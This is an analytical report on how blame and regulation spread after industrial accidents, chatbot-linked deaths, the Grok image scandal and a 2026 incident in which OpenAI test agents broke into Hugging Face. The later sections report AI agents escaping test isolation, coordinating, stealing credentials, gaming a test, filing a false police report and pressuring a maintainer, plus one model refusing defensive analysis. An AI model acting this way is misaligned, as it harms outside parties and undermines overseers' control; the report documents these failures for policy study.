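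The accident may still have prevented a recovery in reactor orders, which figures on cancellations can't show. *How we did not learn to stop worrying and love nuclear power* argues that the accident turned the public against nuclear energy and halted the growth of the American reactor fleet. Without the accident, utilities might have ordered reactors again once interest rates fell. But they would still have had surplus capacity in the mid-1980s, and a 1978 law had opened the market to independent power producers. Koomey and Hultman conclude that such factors together did more than the accident to prevent new orders.

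### Different responses to Chernobyl and Fukushima

On April 26, 1986, a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine and spread radioactive material across Europe. About 30 people died within three months. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) cites a disputed World Health Organization estimate of about 9,000 later cancer deaths. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off the power that cooled the reactors at Fukushima in Japan, which led to meltdowns. Governments responded to these accidents in very different ways:

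| Country | Accident | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | Chernobyl | Held a referendum in 1987 and closed all its nuclear plants |
| Soviet Union | Chernobyl | Slowed construction |
| Germany | Fukushima | Decided to close all its reactors, and finished in 2023 |
| Japan | Fukushima | Shut down all its reactors, then reopened some |
| China | Fukushima | Kept building, and aims for about 110 gigawatts of capacity by 2030 |

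Worldwide, 409 reactors opened in the 32 years before Chernobyl and 194 in the three decades after it, according to The Guardian's *Has the Chernobyl disaster affected the number of nuclear plants built?* (2016). The average fell from about 13 a year to between six and seven. Some of this decline would have happened without the accident, because builders had been starting fewer reactors since the mid-1970s. But Csereklyei found that Chernobyl, unlike Three Mile Island, reduced construction starts, though the effect wore off in some regions.

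Qian (2023), in *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*, found that the slowdown after Chernobyl came from longer construction delays in democracies. As a result, older and less safe plants stayed in use longer. The slowdown was greater in democracies with large fossil fuel reserves, which Qian attributes to the political influence of energy companies. Marginal Revolution's *The Unseen Fallout* (2024) describes related research on how fossil fuel companies and coal miners in the United States and Britain used Chernobyl to lobby against new reactors. But a country with plenty of coal or gas also gives up less when it abandons nuclear power, so the pattern doesn't prove that lobbying was the cause.

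Costs probably mattered too. The Jamestown Foundation's *State-Driven Nuclear Expansion is Winning Energy Race* reports that reactors became cheaper to build in China but much more expensive in Western countries. The Chinese government therefore had a stronger financial reason to keep building them.

Chernobyl's reactor had a Soviet graphite design unlike that of almost any American reactor, yet 58% of people in an ABC News survey said the accident had made them more afraid of a similar one in the United States. After the stablecoin TerraUSD collapsed, by contrast, the coins customers avoided were mostly those with the same design. Unlike people who live near a reactor, these customers could compare one coin's reserves with another's and move their money the same day.

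### How nuclear operators policed one another

After Three Mile Island, American utilities realised that another accident at any plant could endanger all their plants. The scholar Joseph Rees called them "hostages of each other". In October 1979, a presidential commission recommended that the industry set its own standards of excellence. According to the trade association's *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*, utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) by December.

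A shared reputation can also give companies a reason to hide problems. When General Public Utilities sued Babcock & Wilcox, damaging information about both companies began to come out. Trout (2025) reports in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that other plant owners pressed the two companies to settle, and they abruptly did.

INPO inspects plants, collects good practices and gives each operator a report card with recommendations. It relies mainly on peer pressure, because members share figures on how well their plants perform. It also has some financial force, because the operators' mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, sells policies only to INPO members and uses INPO's inspections to help set premiums. A utility that ignores INPO may therefore pay more for insurance.

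If that fails, the NRC can revoke a plant's licence. Trout, drawing on Rees, describes how INPO got one plant owner's chief executive and chief operating officer dismissed by sharing damning information about the company with the NRC. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, had no comparable check when it began.

Trout considers INPO an unusually effective case of self-regulation that substantially raised safety standards. After Chernobyl, nuclear operators around the world set up a similar association. But INPO's effect is hard to separate from that of the NRC, which tightened its own rules and inspections at the same time. INPO also did not bring back orders for new reactors. According to The Option Space, the United States approved no new commercial reactors until 2012. Better safety could not solve the industry's problems with costs and demand, so INPO probably did more to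 protect existing plants than to encourage new ones.

### Why each company relies on the others' care

Trout argues that frontier AI companies face the same problem. Business customers find it hard to judge the risks of each AI system, so they rely partly on the reputation of the company or the industry. A company that neglects safety free-rides on the industry's shared reputation, or "reputation commons", because it keeps the money it saves while its competitors bear much of the damage if it causes a disaster.

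Suppose that five companies share a reputation and that precautions cost each of them $30 million a year. A company that skips them has a 1% chance each year of causing a disaster, which would cost all five companies $1 billion each in lost business. A company that takes them causes no disasters. Ignoring the small chance of two disasters in one year, each company's expected annual cost is:

| | The other four take precautions | The other four skip them |
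|---|---|---|
| It takes precautions | $30 million | $70 million |
| It skips them | $10 million | $50 million |

Whatever the others do, a company saves $20 million by skipping precautions. But if all five skip them, each pays $50 million instead of $30 million. More generally, if precautions cost c and prevent a probability p of a disaster that costs each of n companies L, a company gains from taking them only when

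p × L > c

although the industry as a whole gains whenever

n × p × L > c

The problem is smaller when people blame only the company at fault. In the example, a company that expected to lose more than $3 billion from its own disaster would take precautions without outside pressure. Blaming the whole industry therefore weakens each company's reason to be careful.

Good intentions would not solve the problem either. Trout points to the "unilateralist's curse", in which the chance of a harmful mistake grows with the number of people who can act alone. If each of five well-meaning companies has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model to be safe, the chance that at least one releases such a model is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

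### When insurers or a joint body could help

Insurance can make a company pay each year for the risk of an unlikely disaster. Suppose the company at fault in the example would also owe victims $3 billion. An insurer that covered these damages, and could see which companies took precautions, would charge a careless company about $30 million a year more than a careful one. Precautions would then cost a company $30 million and save it $40 million, made up of $30 million in premiums and $10 million in its own expected loss of business.

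A company that could pay the damages itself and judged the risk correctly would have the same incentive without insurance. Trout argues that AI developers may do neither, because a catastrophe could cost more than they own and start-up founders tend to be overconfident. But ordinary liability insurance covers only what the company owes victims, not the business its competitors lose. A mutual insurer comes closer to solving this problem, because the companies that share the reputation also own the insurer.

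Trout doubts that such an insurer would appear by itself, because overconfident companies buy too little insurance and insurers usually exclude unfamiliar catastrophes. The article therefore proposes a law with several conditions:

- The few companies at the frontier would have to buy at least about $2 billion of cover for specific catastrophic risks, such as the failure of critical infrastructure.
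- They could not use an insurance subsidiary of their own, which would have little reason to restrain its parent company.
- The government would encourage them to form a mutual. If they refused, it could make insurers provide joint cover, probably at a higher price.
- Liability would be clear and strict. If a company could avoid paying by showing that it had followed industry practice, its insurer might prefer to hide evidence or keep standards low.

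Insurance has a mixed record in other industries. In the pollution studies Trout reviews, insurance appeared to reduce catastrophic spills and leaks but sometimes made frequent, minor pollution worse. Three Mile Island happened even though nuclear operators already had liability cover from an investor-owned insurer. Trout takes this as a sign that mutuals work better, but the nuclear mutual arrived alongside INPO and stricter federal rules, so it is unclear how much the mutual itself improved safety.

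A 1975 change in the law made all nuclear operators share the cost of a major accident, but they had to pay only after one happened. Shared liability was not enough by itself to make them create an effective joint body, which they did only after Three Mile Island.

Insurers would also struggle to price coverage for AI catastrophes because there is almost no record of past losses. Trout replies that insurers can refuse to cover companies without certain protections, and that even a crude price based on the size of a company's operations would discourage it from expanding too quickly. Insurers have priced some rare dangers fairly well, including nuclear accidents, but the September 11 attacks caught them unprepared. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in AI insurance, though it did not fund the research.

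AI companies already have a joint body, the Frontier Model Forum, but Trout thinks it is still very far from resembling INPO. Nuclear utilities mostly served separate regions, so they could share safety information without losing customers. AI companies compete directly, and antitrust law limits what they can agree on. A law that required a mutual could protect cooperation on safety from antitrust cases. The government would still need its own power to act against a company that ignored the others, as the NRC could when peer pressure failed.

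## What followed the chatbot deaths and the Grok image scandal?

Deaths linked to AI chatbots led to lawsuits against a few companies and to new rules for every company offering a similar product. When people used Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexual images of real women and children, governments first acted against Grok alone. Some then also turned to general laws. One company, Character.AI, went bankrupt and put its business up for sale, mainly because it cost far more to run than it earned. Neither episode visibly slowed AI development.

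### Lawsuits over deaths

Character.AI offers chatbots that play characters, most of them invented by users. In October 2024 Megan Garcia, a Florida mother, sued the company, its two founders and Google over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had talked at length with its chatbots. The founders had rejoined Google weeks earlier as part of a $2.7 billion deal, according to *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Dupré, 2026).

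The defendants argued that the Constitution's protection of free speech barred the claims, and that product liability law did not apply because the app was not a product. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the claims go ahead. She was not prepared, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech. She also accepted that the app was a product for claims about its design, such as missing age checks, rather than the ideas expressed in it.

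A final judgment along those lines would have encouraged similar claims against every chatbot maker. But the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, and Garcia dropped the case for good that October. *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026) reviewed court records up to October 25 and found that no court had held any chatbot company liable for a death or injury.

The cases against OpenAI are still open. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued the company over his conversations with ChatGPT. A California court grouped 12 such cases in February 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) describes a motion covering eight of them, five of which concerned the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. By December the group included 33 cases, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over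 Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would protect the company from the stricter standards that apply to products.

| Who sued | Defendant | When | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia | Character.AI, its founders and Google | October 2024 | Settled, and dropped in October 2026 |
| Families in Texas, Colorado and New York | Character.AI and others | From December 2024 | Settled, and dropped in October 2026 |
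| Families and users in the California group | OpenAI | From August 2025 | Still before the court in December 2026 |
| Estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself | OpenAI | December 2025 | A federal judge refused to dismiss it in April 2026 |
| Florida | OpenAI | June 2026 | No ruling by late October |
| Eight other states | OpenAI | October 14, 2026 | No ruling by late October |

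The April ruling in the Soelberg case gives little indication of whether OpenAI was at fault. It concerned OpenAI's argument that the federal suit should not continue alongside another the family had filed in state court (The Answer San Diego, *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*).

The eight states that sued in October were Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states filed separately but used the same outside lawyers and many identical passages. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling parents and other customers that its products were safe when they were not. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent, and cite the July 2026 break-in at the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's models.

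Such suits can be expensive. In August 2026 the social media company Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state over harm to teenagers, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). But only eight states sued OpenAI, compared with the 42 whose attorneys general took part in the 2023 litigation against Meta, and all of the eight except Arizona have Republican attorneys general. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), OpenAI replied that it wanted policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company". OpenAI had an interest in spreading the burden, as Union Carbide did after Bhopal.

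### Rules for companies that families had not sued

The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, questioned many companies besides those in court. On September 11, 2025, it ordered seven companies to explain how they tested and monitored companion chatbots and how they protected children. The seven were Alphabet (Google's parent), Character.AI, Instagram, Meta (Instagram's parent), OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The commission issued the orders as part of a study and did not accuse anyone of breaking the law.

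Meta, Snap and xAI had no part in the deaths that Garcia and the Raines sued over. But in August 2025 Reuters had revealed internal Meta guidelines that allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. The commission therefore had some evidence, as well as grounds for suspicion, that the problem was common to the industry.

State laws went further, because they also apply to companies that nobody has accused of wrongdoing. New York's law, which took effect on November 5, 2025, requires companion chatbots to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts by directing the user to help, and to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a person. California's SB 243, which took effect on January 1, 2026, has similar requirements. It also adds protections for children, such as measures against sexually explicit content, and lets people harmed by a violation sue the operator.

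Garcia campaigned for SB 243, and the governor of California signed it less than a year after she filed her suit. Congress was slower, taking three years after Vioxx and after Terra's collapse. On the day he signed SB 243, the governor vetoed a stricter bill that could have kept many companion chatbots away from children altogether. SB 243 required some engineering work from companies but let them keep their young customers. Washington and Oregon passed their own companion chatbot laws in 2026, due to take effect in January 2027.

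### Why Character.AI went bankrupt

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. The company's accounts suggest that lawsuits and regulators played a smaller part than this statement implies.

Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) gives figures from the chief executive's statement to the court. Between January and August 2026, the company spent $56.1 million on computing and $19.7 million on employees, or about $9.5 million a month in total. Its revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million a month, so even its best month would have fallen more than $4 million short before legal costs. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*,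 reports that the company said its business was unsustainable even without its legal problems.

The deaths may still have hastened Character.AI's end. In November 2025 the company stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its chatbots, and it lost part of its audience as a result. Koebler points out that other AI companies also lose money but keep raising more or subsidise their chatbots with advertising revenue. Investors may have been less willing to rescue a company with Character.AI's legal record. Cruise was in much the same position after its crash in San Francisco.

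In December Character.AI chose a buyer for its app, brand and AI models that had bid more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash. Disney bid another $20 million, mostly for a licence to use some of the technology. Investors had valued the company at $1 billion in 2023. The sales still needed a judge's approval at a hearing scheduled for December 7 and 8.

The sale counts as a firm exit, but the chatbots will keep running if it goes through. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company's statement, says adult users will keep their characters and past conversations, while under-18s' accounts will not pass to the buyer. Attorneys general from 42 states objected to the terms, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). They wanted the old privacy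 promises to bind the new owner, especially for children's conversations.

### The Grok images

In late December 2025, users of the social network X, which xAI owned, began replying to photographs of women by asking Grok to put the women in bikinis or remove their clothes. Grok often generated the images and posted them publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

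On January 9, 2026, xAI limited image-making on X to paying subscribers. After critics objected that this merely put a price on abuse, it announced on January 14 that Grok on X would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes. Several governments took action that month, and French prosecutors and a Dutch court followed:

| Place | Action in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines | Blocked Grok in January and restored access within about three weeks, after promises of better safeguards |
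| United Kingdom | The communications regulator, Ofcom, began investigating X on January 12 |
| California | The attorney general began investigating xAI on January 14 and demanded two days later that it stop |
| European Union | The European Commission opened a formal investigation of X on January 26 |
| France | Prosecutors searched X's Paris office on February 3, as part of an investigation that had begun over other matters |
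| Netherlands | In March a court in Amsterdam ordered xAI to stop making such images or pay €100,000 a day |

The blocks were the quickest penalty, but they were short and covered countries that probably bring xAI little revenue. The investigations could cost more, since Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue and the European Commission up to 6%. The Commission's €120 million fine on X in December 2025 was for misleading verification badges and poor access to data, not the images.

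xAI's business kept growing during the scandal. The analytics firm Apptopia estimated that Grok's share of the American chatbot market rose from 14% in December 2025 to 17.8% in January 2026. The publicity may have attracted some of those users, although X also promotes Grok heavily. On January 6 xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion. Investors had probably agreed to most of that before the scandal, so it is weak evidence that they did not care. In February Musk's rocket company SpaceX bought xAI at a valuation of $250 billion, but Musk controlled both companies, so that price wasn't an independent judgement either.

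The US government kept working with xAI. It had given the company a defence contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. On January 12, the day Ofcom opened its investigation, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that Grok would join the AI models available on the Pentagon's networks. In February the Pentagon agreed to allow xAI's models on classified systems too. American officials evidently cared more about Grok's usefulness to the armed forces than about how people had used it on X.

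### Did the cause decide who took the blame?

The early responses fit the idea of systemic attribution fairly well. Families described similar conversations on Character.AI and ChatGPT, and in March 2026 a father sued Google over his son's suicide, which followed long exchanges with the company's Gemini chatbot. All three companies train chatbots to be agreeable and to keep conversations going, so lawmakers had reason to suspect a common cause. xAI, by contrast, had advertised Grok's looser limits, added a "spicy" mode for sexual content to its image generator in 2025, and connected the generator to a social network where anyone could see the results. A regulator could reasonably treat the scandal as xAI's own doing.

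There is evidence against this reading in both cases. If people had blamed all chatbots equally for the deaths, the eight states would have had no obvious reason to sue only OpenAI. Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the families, says in its *Case Update* that the coordinated California cases arise from GPT-4o, a single OpenAI model, which points to a fault in one product. But the states say ChatGPT has nearly half of the American market. A chatbot with ten times as many users as a competitor would be linked to about ten times as many deaths even if both were equally safe, so the number of suits against OpenAI doesn't prove that its product was worse.

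The Grok scandal also led to rules for companies that had nothing to do with it. In February 2026 the British government said it would bring all AI chatbots under its law against illegal online content, which had not covered some of them. In May negotiators for the European Parliament and EU governments agreed to ban AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent or images of child abuse. On January 13 the US Senate passed a bill that would let victims of such images sue the people who made them.

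Some of these rules were already in progress before the Grok scandal. The Senate had passed a version of its bill in 2024. Britain had passed a law in 2025 making it a crime to create intimate images without consent, and the scandal led ministers to bring that offence into force in February 2026. They had also announced a ban on "nudification" apps in December 2025, shortly before the scandal. Smaller companies had sold such apps for years, and *Wired* reported that December that people were getting Google's and OpenAI's chatbots to put women in bikinis too. Grok made these images unusually easily and publicly, but the ability to make them was common.

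The type of response, whether a lawsuit, a block or legislation, may explain the pattern better than beliefs about the cause do. A lawsuit needs a defendant and a government can block one service at a time, so both tend to fall on a single company. Legislatures usually write rules for a whole category of product. Both episodes led to action of each kind, and differed mainly in which came first. Two cases can't show how much beliefs about the cause also mattered, especially when the harms were so different. Anyone could see what Grok had made, while the families' claims about why someone died depend on private conversations and are still in dispute.

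### Changes to products

The companies mostly changed who could use their chatbots and what the chatbots would do. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025 and a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026. In October the watchdog group Common Sense Media said that some of the teenage version's protections did not work as intended, and urged OpenAI to restrict ChatGPT to adults until they did. Character.AI's changes may have had more effect. Kentucky's suit against the company alleges that its chatbots encouraged users to starve and harm themselves in 2025. A year later, Oberoi could not get the chatbots to repeat this (*Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, 2026), though one journalist's test is weak evidence.

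Character.AI stopped developing its own large models and adapted freely available ones instead. But it told the bankruptcy court that it did this to save money, and it was not one of the companies leading AI research. OpenAI and xAI kept releasing new models. The states' complaints accuse OpenAI of rushing out releases without enough safety testing, which suggests that the lawsuits had not slowed it down.

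## Who bore the consequences when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face?

OpenAI bore most of the direct consequences of the July 2026 break-in. It paused some of its training, 15 states told it to preserve evidence, and California sued it in November. But other AI companies soon reported similar incidents, and campaigners sued five companies together. Congress had passed no law in response by mid-November, and the White House relied on voluntary commitments.

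### What happened in July 2026

OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could attack software. The test used AI agents, which are copies of a model that carry out long tasks without a person directing each step. The agents were supposed to work separately, without internet access. Instead, hundreds of them got online, worked together and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

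According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an AI agent had attacked it. The company reported the attack to the police but did not know who was responsible. OpenAI admitted on July 21 that its models had carried out the attack. On August 26, OpenAI published a technical report, and METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, published an independent investigation.

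In July, OpenAI (2026) said that the agents had been trying to steal the answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives a more complicated explanation, in which most of the agents already had the answers but believed that the test would also check how they had found them. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents gained nothing by continuing.

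The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. They also got into OpenAI's systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI says the events did not affect its customers' data. Booth describes the immediate consequences as limited in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026), but points out that similar behaviour in a hospital or power grid could have done much more harm.

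Accounts differ on how OpenAI found out. OpenAI says its monitoring raised an alarm on July 19 and its staff linked the alarm to Hugging Face the next day. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI has claimed that it learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. Either way, Hugging Face had caught the intrusion and announced the attack before OpenAI knew its models were responsible.

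### What it cost OpenAI

OpenAI had missed several chances to stop the agents. In late May, about six weeks before the break-in, one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff decided the test could continue. OpenAI says the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know how significant the agents' messages were. That account describes poor communication and bad judgement, rather than managers overruling staff who wanted to stop. California alleges more broadly that the company "ignored or missed" the signs.

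State officials reacted within two weeks of OpenAI's disclosure. MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reports that 15 attorneys general, led by Iowa's, told the company to keep everything related to the intrusion. Alabama went further and issued a subpoena, which its Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced on August 24. Eight states sued OpenAI in October, using the break-in as an extra argument in a dispute mainly about chatbots. Bernard and Hendrix note that many of the states' claims echoed those against Meta.

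California's November 16 suit over the break-in itself names OpenAI and no other AI company. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and that its testing is a public nuisance, meaning conduct that endangers the community as a whole. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices, pay penalties and give up any profits from the practices he considers unlawful, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

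Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his inquiry. He says the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of every incident. On July 28, OpenAI had described only "a small number of cases" in which its models used other people's exposed credentials, besides the attack on Hugging Face. The two statements may refer to different kinds of incidents. Cruise lost regulators' trust by concealing its crash, whereas OpenAI publicly named itself within about a day of connecting its models to the attack. OpenAI says it has worked constructively with Bonta's office and published detailed reports.

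The known financial costs are modest. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports expert estimates that the computing power OpenAI used to investigate the attack cost $4 million to $15 million. The higher figure is about what Cruise lost every two days in 2023. Preventing another attack may cost more than investigating this one. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers. If half of OpenAI's computing required this monitoring, its total use would rise by about 10% for as long as the monitoring continued.

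At least four senior people who had worked on safety or ethics left OpenAI around this time, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) does not give their reasons. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought more researchers would have left if OpenAI had not paused some of its work. Sam Altman was still chief executive in November.

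The effect on customers and investors is harder to establish. The day after OpenAI's disclosure, cybersecurity researcher Jake Williams asked why any business would trust the company with sensitive data again. In late July Altman was in Washington to push for the quick release of the company's latest model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). By October 1 OpenAI was introducing Dots, a system of autonomous agents within ChatGPT. These moves suggest that OpenAI was confident, but they don't show whether customers still trusted it. OpenAI had no listed shares in July, so an event study can't measure how investors reacted. In mid-August people still expected both OpenAI and Anthropic to sell shares to the public.

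### Other companies had similar incidents

Anthropic and Meta both said in the weeks after the attack that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. Someone had accidentally given Anthropic's models internet access, so they had not broken out of a closed environment. OpenAI's disclosure may have encouraged the other two companies to check their records or speak up, but Anthropic had already reported one incident in April. It discovered that incident when its Mythos model, which had gained unauthorised access, emailed a researcher.

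The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had a similar failure in July. According to its October report *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during a test and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute had left internet access on and cyber safeguards off. It says no harm resulted. Poor control of tests was therefore not limited to AI companies.

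These incidents make it hard to measure spillover from OpenAI's failure. Anthropic had no part in the attack on Hugging Face, but critics could blame it for its own conduct as well as for belonging to the same industry. In Chang and Rim's experiments, reports of similar trouble at other companies made people more likely to see a failure as common to the industry. By the autumn, there were many such reports about AI companies.

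On November 12 four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, and asked a judge to stop them from developing or releasing new models. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with OpenAI's break-in and then gives four other examples:

- An OpenAI agent tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library.
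- An OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health database.
- An Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false report.
- An Anthropic model bypassed a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts.

None of the complaint's opening examples involves Google, Meta or SpaceX. Instead, it quotes warnings about catastrophe from those companies' own leaders or researchers. It also cites a November 10 filing in which Anthropic, then preparing to go public, told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Warnings that companies publish to seem responsible, or to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, can become evidence against them after a competitor's failure.

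The nonprofits and California sued in the same court, four days apart, under the same unfair competition law. Both cases started from the same break-in, but California wants orders against one company, while the nonprofits want to halt development at five. Lawsuits usually target one company, but campaigners who object to the technology itself have a reason to sue several. They may find it harder to win. According to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026), the nonprofits argue that they were harmed by having to divert money and staff from other work. A judge would probably find it easier to order one company to test its models more safely than to halt development at five on the basis of that claim.

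### The dispute over open-weight models

The break-in also intensified an argument about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with a leading American model, which refused because the request looked like preparation for an attack. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

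Companies that favoured open models quickly made use of Hugging Face's experience. On July 24 Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and others published a letter urging the US government not to ban open models. OpenAI and Google signed later. On July 27 dozens of companies led by the chip maker Nvidia formed the Open Secure AI Alliance to build open tools for defending against cyberattacks. In its announcement, Nvidia cited what happened to Hugging Face as proof that defenders need models they can run themselves.

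The same incident also supports the opposite case. Open models are about three to six months behind the best closed ones, according to *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026). If that gap holds, anyone will soon be able to download a model capable of a similar attack. Users can sometimes remove a model's safeguards. Anthropic neither signed the letter nor joined the alliance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he would not support a ban on open models, but called for government testing of all models, open or closed, above a certain level of capability.

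This dispute was under way before OpenAI disclosed the break-in on July 21. Axios had reported the previous day that the Trump administration was considering a ban on the leading Chinese models. The letter and the alliance do not bind anyone outside them, but they gave the industry a response ready if the government decided to act.

### Laws, bills and voluntary commitments

No law required OpenAI to disclose the break-in. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large AI companies to report an incident only if it could kill or seriously injure over 50 people or destroy property worth over $1 billion. Alex Bores, who sponsored the New York law, said the version the legislature passed would have covered the break-in. He blamed lobbying by OpenAI and others for the weaker version the governor signed.

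Most AI rules also barely cover models that a company uses only internally. Officials sometimes missed the distinction between internal and released models. In the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, the state accuses OpenAI of having "released" an experimental model. OpenAI says the model that did most of the damage was a research prototype it never meant to release.

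The table compares the main responses involving companies other than OpenAI with California's lawsuit.

| Response | Who it covers | Is it binding? | Latest known position | Evidence that the break-in caused it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's lawsuit | OpenAI | Only if a court orders changes | Filed November 16 | Strong, because the case is about the break-in |
| Nonprofits' lawsuit | Five AI companies | Only if a court orders a halt | Filed November 12 | Fairly strong, though the complaint cites other incidents and older warnings |
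| Open Secure AI Alliance | Dozens of companies | No | Formed July 27 | Fairly strong, since Nvidia cited the attack, but the dispute is older |
| Bills in Congress | Depends on the bill | Only if they pass | Not law by November 12 | Mixed, because earlier events had already alarmed lawmakers |
| White House accord | Six companies | No | Outside auditors due by December 31 | Weak, because the White House was already considering a similar idea |
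| Outside assessors | Anthropic and OpenAI | Only under each company's own agreements | Announced in October and November | Moderate, because METR called for such access after the attack |

U.S. officials had begun to worry about AI-powered hacking months before the break-in. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model whose ability to find security flaws alarmed national security officials and bank regulators. *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reports that in early June President Trump signed an order inviting companies to let the government test new models for up to 30 days before release. That same week, the government put export controls on Mythos and a related model, Fable, after Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic had to switch both models off for everyone until the government lifted the controls two weeks later.

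The export controls were binding and interrupted Anthropic's business, which made them tougher than the voluntary commitments that followed the break-in. The American government imposed them even though nobody had reported that either Anthropic model had attacked another company. So before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the government had already shown that it was willing to restrict a single AI company.

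On September 29, Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general). Reuters reported on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to create internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, but the commitments remain voluntary.

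Bloomberg reported in mid-July, before OpenAI's disclosure, that the White House was reviewing a proposal for the industry to regulate itself through a standards body. The attack may still have hastened the accord, which was signed ten weeks after the disclosure and six days after news that one of OpenAI's agents had got into the Australian government's site. In Kingdon's terms, a proposal was ready before the policy window opened, and it suited an administration that opposed compulsory licensing.

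Some members of Congress wanted more, including Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who called for mandatory independent testing and disclosure of security incidents. But neither the AI Kill Switch Act nor a bipartisan House bill on audits had become law by November 12, when Swenson reported that Congress had stopped short of regulating AI. Democrats had just won control of Congress and had stressed the need for regulation. Any bill that hasn't passed before the new Congress meets in January will have to be reintroduced.

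The arrangements with outside assessors are probably a more direct result of the break-in. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR called for independent investigations of such incidents after the attack. It argued that researchers would need to run the models involved, read complete records of what they did and interview staff. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that six METR staff would have access similar to that of Anthropic employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. All four can publish their findings independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A company that invites assessors in can later change the terms,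 whereas a bank can't change the terms on which government examiners inspect it.

### A lapse by one company or a problem with frontier AI?

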